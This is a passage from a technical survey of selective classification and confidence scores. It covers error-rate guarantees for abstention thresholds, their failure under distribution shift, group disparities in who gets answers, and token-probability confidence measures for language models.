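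The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by k, the number of thresholds tried. With 12 thresholds, the upper bound on the error rate for 10 errors among 2,000 rises from 0.85% to about 1.1%. The same threshold therefore meets a 1% target only if the user fixed it in advance instead of finding it by searching.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turns this into an algorithm. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples, a target error rate and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sorts the examples by score and tries the middle score as the threshold. If the binomial bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps. Each bound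 uses δ divided by the number of steps.

They used MSP as the score, set δ to 0.001 and tested the chosen thresholds on separate images. In the last row, a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the network's top five.

| Data and network | Target error | Test error | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
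| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59.4% |

Test error stayed below the target in every published case, but the published bounds look too tight. On CIFAR-10, the 1% rule accepted about 3,910 labelled images with about 31 errors. The published bound is 0.99%, but solving the binomial equation for those counts gives about 1.5%. For the top-five result on ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. These counts do not support the claimed 99.9% confidence.

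The proof also has a gap because it treats each threshold in the search as fixed in advance, although the labels determine which one the algorithm tries next. A more conservative correction accounts for every threshold the search could have reached.

*ShiftGuard* makes a cautious correction for all 315 combinations of five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of labelled set, because picking the best score on the same labels is also a search. With a target error rate of 5%, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845 of 1,000 labelled images, including 15 errors, for an observed error rate of 1.8%. The bound on the error rate would be about 2.7% for a threshold fixed in advance, but it is 4.04% after the correction. On the test set, the rule accepted 84.8% of images with an error rate of 2.06%. With only 250 labelled images, the strictest threshold needed to meet the target cut coverage to 70.8%.

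A user with enough labels can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one labelled set and computing the bound on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives guarantees for both approaches. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the 2017 algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

Choosing a threshold without a confidence bound is risky. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated choosing the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate met the target. With 200 labelled examples, the true error rate exceeded the 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Rules with a corrected Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeded the target in these trials, but they accepted almost no examples. To certify a 5% error rate with this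 correction, a threshold has to accept at least 149 of the 200 examples, even if none of them is an error.

### What the guarantee assumes

All these bounds assume that the labelled examples and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under distribution shift this assumption fails, and the bounds no longer limit the error rate above the threshold.

Zhou and Wang measured the effect with six simulated groups that differed in error rate and typical score. When they mixed all six groups into both the labelled set and the test set, the certified rule never exceeded a 10% target in 100 trials. When they set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, the rule exceeded the target in 27 trials, although the guarantee allows only 10. The same calculation had worked on the mixed groups, so the bound was sound.

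They found similar failures with a detector of AI-generated images. At a single threshold, undetected fakes made up at most 2% of accepted images for two image generators but 23% to 30% for two others. Whether the rule met its target on unseen generators depended almost entirely on how many of the hard ones were among them. Setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one nearly eliminated the failures in the simulation, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

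OOD detection has a similar problem. A user can set a threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs using only those inputs, but the 95% doesn't measure how many OOD inputs will also pass. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with such a threshold accepted about half of realistic OOD images and nearly all noise far from the training data.

Suppose the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 10 of those 950 are misclassified, for an error rate of about 1%. If 100 new-class inputs also arrive and half pass, the error rate rises to 6%. If nearly all pass, it rises to about 10%.

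### Who benefits from abstaining

A guarantee on the overall error rate can hold even when one group's error rate is much higher. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets where a misleading cue usually appears with the correct label. They trained ordinary networks, used MSP as the score and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as they raised the threshold.

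| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Usual worst group | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid, no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic, mentions Christianity | Mixed |
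| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Neutral, with negation | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so a user who checked only the average would have concluded that abstaining worked. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The X-ray case is the most worrying. Doctors treat fluid in the chest with a chest tube, so patients who have fluid but no tube are the ones who may still be undiagnosed.

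If groups start with different accuracies, their accuracies would rise by different amounts even under a rule that accepts the same fraction of right predictions, and the same fraction of wrong ones, in every group. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them at random, regardless of group. If a rule keeps half of all right predictions and a tenth of all wrong ones, the reference would raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04), or 88%. With MSP, accuracy in the worst groups was well below this reference.

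### Signed margins

Their explanation uses a signed margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is half the log-odds of MSP, plus a constant when there are more than two classes. With two classes, the signed margin is therefore half the training margin defined earlier.

A threshold τ removes everything between −τ and τ. The right predictions that remain are those above τ, and the wrong ones are those below −τ. If F(t) is the share of a group's signed margins below t, the group's accuracy after abstaining is

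A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

The table applies this formula to three groups whose signed margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean signed margin | Accuracy with no abstaining | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the third group, most predictions are wrong, and the wrong ones lie further from zero than the correct ones. Raising the threshold therefore removes correct predictions faster than wrong ones. If this group makes up 10% of inputs and the first group makes up the rest, average accuracy still rises from 79% to 90%.

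Jones and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution. As the threshold rises, accuracy never falls if it starts at 50% or more, and never rises if it starts below 50%. CelebA is consistent with this result because the network was wrong on more than half of its worst group. The result does not explain the mixed curves on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Worst-group accuracy on those datasets started above 50%, but the signed margins were skewed towards confident errors, so they were not symmetric.

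Retraining with group DRO, which minimises the training loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, gave the groups similar accuracies and similar signed margins. Abstaining then raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the random reference. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, which many users lack.

### When the margin follows the background

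Sahoo and colleagues examined how the choice of confidence score affects which groups a system gives answers for. They used three vision-language models, OpenAI CLIP, LAION CLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text such as "a photo of a waterbird". They did not train the models further, and they compared the scores on the same predictions.

Their split of the top two logits into an average (typicality) and a difference (separability) shows how an image's background can affect confidence. Suppose a bird alone produces a logit of 10 for the correct class and 7 for the other, and the background adds 2 to the logit of whichever class usually appears against it.

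| Background | Logits, correct and other class | Typicality | Separability (the margin) | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 12, 7 | 9.5 | 5 | 12 |
| Unusual | 10, 9 | 9.5 | 1 | 10 |

The prediction is right both times, but the margin falls by 4 and the maximum logit by 2. A rule based on the margin is therefore more likely to reject the bird on the unusual background.

To test this on images, Sahoo and colleagues made 23,176 composites, placing the same birds on different land and water scenes. Switching between land and water changed the margin 1.39 to 1.93 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. For typicality, the ratio was only 1.04 to 1.09. The Waterbirds test images, which are also birds pasted onto scenes, show the same pattern. Even among correct predictions, the margin separated birds on usual backgrounds from birds on unusual ones with an AUROC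 of 67% to 72%. Pasted images can look unnatural, so neither result shows how strong the effect would be in ordinary photographs.

They then set one threshold per score to accept about 80% of inputs. The coverage gap in the table is overall coverage minus the lowest coverage of any group, in percentage points. NICO++ contains 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.

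| Data | Model | Coverage gap, margin | Coverage gap, maximum logit | Error among accepted, margin | Error among accepted, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Waterbirds | LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | 7.3 | 4.7 | 5.2% | 9.3% |
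| NICO++ | SigLIP | 9.6 | 5.3 | 1.9% | 5.8% |

On Waterbirds, using the maximum logit made abstentions much more even across groups but increased errors overall. MSP would not have helped, because with two classes it ranks inputs exactly as the margin does. On NICO++, the maximum logit narrowed the gap less or not at all, and it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

A completely random score would accept every group equally, so a smaller coverage gap is not by itself evidence of a better score. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the margin and recorded the gap and error rate at each level. On Waterbirds, the maximum logit's error rate was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than that of a noisy margin with the same gap. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, a noisy margin did at least as well as the maximum logit on both measures.

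An audit of an abstaining classifier therefore needs each group's coverage as well as its error rate. A group can have few accepted errors because the system refuses to answer for most of its members. The groups in this study were backgrounds and contexts, so we can't tell from its results how evenly any of these scores would work across groups of people.

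## Token probabilities as confidence in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies the softmax and picks the next token. Every score discussed so far can therefore be computed at each step, but a token's score does not always measure confidence in the answer.

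### From answer letters to free text

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the letters act as classes, so MSP and the logit margin have their usual meaning.

In free text, a language model divides probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose a user asks who the first US president was, and the model assigns these probabilities to the possible first tokens of its answer.

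| First token | Probability | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| George | 0.42 | George Washington |
| Washington | 0.40 | George Washington |
| John | 0.10 | John Adams |
| All others | 0.08 | Various |

The MSP is 0.42 and the margin is only ln(0.42 / 0.40), or 0.05, so a threshold on either would probably reject the answer. But both scores are low because the probability is split between two wordings of the same answer. Together the wordings have a probability of 0.82, and the margin between Washington and Adams is ln(0.82 / 0.10), or 2.1.

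For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model lettered options before it answered. Another solution is to sample many answers and count those with the same meaning together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models that have only been pretrained are well calibrated when measured this way, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

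A longer answer also has many token probabilities to combine. Their product is the probability of the whole text, which shrinks as the text gets longer. A common correction is the geometric mean, which *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) writes as

exp((1/n) Σ_t ln P_t),

where n is the number of tokens and P_t the probability of the token at position t. The mean can hide the one token that matters. If an answer has 19 tokens at 0.99 and a decisive digit at 0.40, its score is 0.946, slightly higher than that of an answer with all 20 tokens at 0.94.

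Kadavath and colleagues found that the average log-probability of an answer partly separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They also tried the entropy of the model's answers, estimated from 200 samples per question. On programming problems, entropy worked less well as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

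### Early results on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, MMLU and other question sets. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The researchers did not report how well the probability of the chosen letter ranked right answers above wrong ones.

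Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured that ranking in 14 chat models, on five question sets with two prompt phrasings. They recorded the MSP and the maximum logit at the answer letter. The table gives averages in percent for some of the models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
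|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 | 63.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 | 65.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 | – |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). However, MSP separated correct from incorrect answers better in more accurate models (the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of MSP was 0.83). The maximum logit beat MSP only for SOLAR and Mixtral.

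Guessing probably explains part of the link between accuracy and AUROC. A model that guesses the right letter by luck has no more reason to be confident than one that guesses wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives the resulting limit. If a model has accuracy a, the chance rate is c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly, then it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers, and no score computed from its output can have an AUROC above

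K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a).

With four options, the AUROC limit is 61% for a model that is right 30% of the time and 96% for one that is right 80% of the time. A weak model's low AUROC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the confidence score is poor. The formula is an idealisation because real models can rule out some options without knowing the answer, but all 16 combinations of model and question set that Althoubi checked stayed below the limit.

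Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain, using 20 labelled questions to choose the threshold. A right answer scored one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus two. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 35.2 to 46.5 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

### What post-training does to calibration and ranking

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model by training it further on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated but became less so after this post-training.

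Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the pretrained Mistral 7B model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Unlike preference optimisation, the first two kinds of training use cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities.

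Calibration can get worse without making the ranking of answers by confidence worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. If post-training had only multiplied the logits by 2.5, the order of the answers by logit margin would be unchanged. The result is consistent with an unchanged order but doesn't prove it, because a calibration curve averages over many questions and some of their ranks could have changed.

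The high AUROCs of the better chat models show that post-training leaves a usable ranking, but Plaut and colleagues tested no pretrained versions, so their results can't show whether the ranking was better before. A direct test would compute one model's AUROC on the same questions before and after post-training.

### Choosing an answer by the gap between the top two tokens

A confidence score can also choose between several answers to one question. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used one to find answers that a pretrained model had reasoned out. They took the ten most probable first tokens, let the model continue from each, and scored each result by

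Δ = (1/n) Σ_t (p_t¹ − p_t²),

where the sum covers only the n tokens of the final answer, and p_t¹ and p_t² are the largest and second-largest probabilities at position t. This is the gap between probabilities, not the logit margin.

In one example, a shop sells glasses at $5 each, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and a customer wants 16. The model's default answer was $60, with a gap of 0.029. The continuation from another first token included the calculation and gave the right answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994.

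On the first 100 problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-2 Large got 44% right by default. Picking the continuation with the largest gap raised its accuracy to 72%, while picking the one with the highest length-normalised probability raised it to 51%. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, picking by the largest gap raised accuracy from 57% to 95%.

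Much of this gain came from finding continuations that contained reasoning, rather than from detecting errors in the reasoning. On those 100 problems, 88% of the continuations with the largest gap contained a chain of reasoning, while the default answers often had none. Current reasoning models already write such chains, so the harder task is to tell good chains from bad ones.

### Confidence along a long chain

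Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, attempt this with a method called DeepConf. It samples many chains for a problem and defines the token confidence at position i as

C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j ln P_i(j),

where the sum covers the k most probable tokens. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

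However, token confidence doesn't always rise and fall with MSP. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 give a token confidence of 3.9, higher than in the first example, even though the top token is less probable. As with MSP at a high temperature, very unlikely tokens can strongly affect the score.

DeepConf averages token confidence over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It then scores a chain by its lowest window, by the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens ("tail confidence"). It can keep only the highest-scoring chains and take a confidence-weighted vote among them. The table gives accuracy in percent on mathematics competitions with 512 chains per problem.

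| Model | Competition | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% of chains by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

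Weighting the votes barely changed accuracy, and the gains came from discarding chains. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain is about four problems and GPT-OSS-120B's four-point loss is about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers.

DeepConf can also stop a chain as soon as confidence in one window falls below a threshold. With the stricter of two settings, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the competitions than generating 512 full chains, mostly with similar or better accuracy. Some of that reduction comes from agreement between chains rather than token confidence, because the method also stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote goes to one answer.

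Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, offers a simpler explanation for why the confidence of the lowest-confidence window predicts correctness. A longer chain has more windows, so its minimum confidence tends to be lower by chance, and longer chains are also wrong more often. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how well each score ranked correct chains above incorrect ones for the same problem.

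| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Shortest chain first | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| Lowest window, effect of length removed | 48.6 | 52.0 |

After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the lowest window average was no better than chance. To check the mechanism, Mallappa followed single chains as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500, the lowest window average fell by a mean of 0.74, but by only 0.15 when the same tokens were shuffled. Confidence drifts slowly along a real chain, so even an average over a long window can fall far.

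The result seriously challenges DeepConf's interpretation, but it comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong chains to compare. Repeating the experiment on the larger models that Fu and colleagues used, with a filter that keeps the shortest chains, would show how much of their gain depends on confidence.

Length is also an unreliable substitute. Althoubi found that length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 76% to 97% on open-ended mathematics but only 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions.

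### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

A model's chain of thought usually determines the answer before the model states it, so the final step may be little more than copying. The probabilities of the answer tokens can then be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Althoubi tested this with Qwen3 models at 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. In a formula fitted to combine six confidence signals, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability for the 8B model was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. With reasoning on, greater certainty about the answer token therefore counted as a sign of error. The 32B model's coefficient was negative in both modes. Each coefficient depends on the other five signals, so these results aren't evidence that log-probability alone would rank wrong answers above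 correct ones. A related score, the entropy at the answer tokens, was unstable by itself, with an AUROC that ranged from 39% to 80% for a single model depending on the question set.

Agreement between samples was more reliable. Across Althoubi's eight models, the entropy of eight sampled answers had an average AUROC of 83% to 88%. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) also found that agreement detected mistakes better than stated confidence and, where available, token probabilities.

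Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If three of eight samples are right, the vote picks the right answer when the five wrong ones all differ, but picks the wrong answer with 62.5% agreement when they all match. Reasoning made matching wrong answers more common in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning. The AUROC of agreement on that set fell only slightly, from 95% to 92%.

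Token confidence did not make up for this weakness. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. This agrees with the middle column of Fu and colleagues' results. Althoubi did not test discarding chains, the step that produced Fu and colleagues' gains. However, that step did not help consistently in Mallappa's experiment either.

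### Comparison with stated confidence

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that these numbers become better calibrated as the chain of reasoning proceeds, but that models seldom state a confidence below 55%. This narrow range makes it hard to set a strict threshold.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared token probabilities with stated confidence for detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless cases, stated confidence caught 15.5% of real cases with reasoning and 10% without. Scores computed from the probabilities of the classification tokens did better. The answer in these tasks is a fixed label, so the problem of different wordings does not arise.

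The two approaches can be combined by reading the token probabilities of the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probabilities P(d) of the ten possible digits after "0." and computes

c = Σ_d P(d)(d/10 + 0.05).

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.83 rather than 0.9. Training the model to state better-calibrated confidence raised the AUROC of this score from 83.6% to 87.7% on familiar kinds of question, so further training can improve the ranking as well as the probabilities.

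### Questions beyond the model's knowledge

A question the model can't answer is like an input from a class it wasn't trained on, and there is little evidence that token probabilities detect such questions. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

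They did better by training the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, these predictions had an AUROC of 86% on new trivia questions but only 62% on GSM8K and 61% on a passage-completion task. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reasoning model's confidence before its chain of reasoning, which should estimate whether it can solve the problem, from its confidence afterward, which should estimate whether this particular answer is right.

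More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning usually improved calibration, but increased calibration error on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, where accuracy had stopped rising. The models could still have ranked their answers well, with higher confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones, because calibration error does not measure ranking.

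### Which models provide the scores

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Qwen3, GPT-OSS or Llama, can read all its logits. For closed models, access to logits depends on the provider. When Plaut and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's API returned probabilities but not logits, so their table has no maximum logit results for those models.

Many of the scores can be computed from token probabilities alone. The top two probabilities give the logit margin if they come from a softmax at T = 1. Wang and Zhou's gap also needs only the top two, and DeepConf needs the top k (Mallappa used 20). The maximum logit and the energy score can't be recovered from probabilities. If a provider returns only text, the user can measure confidence only by the model's stated confidence and the agreement between samples.
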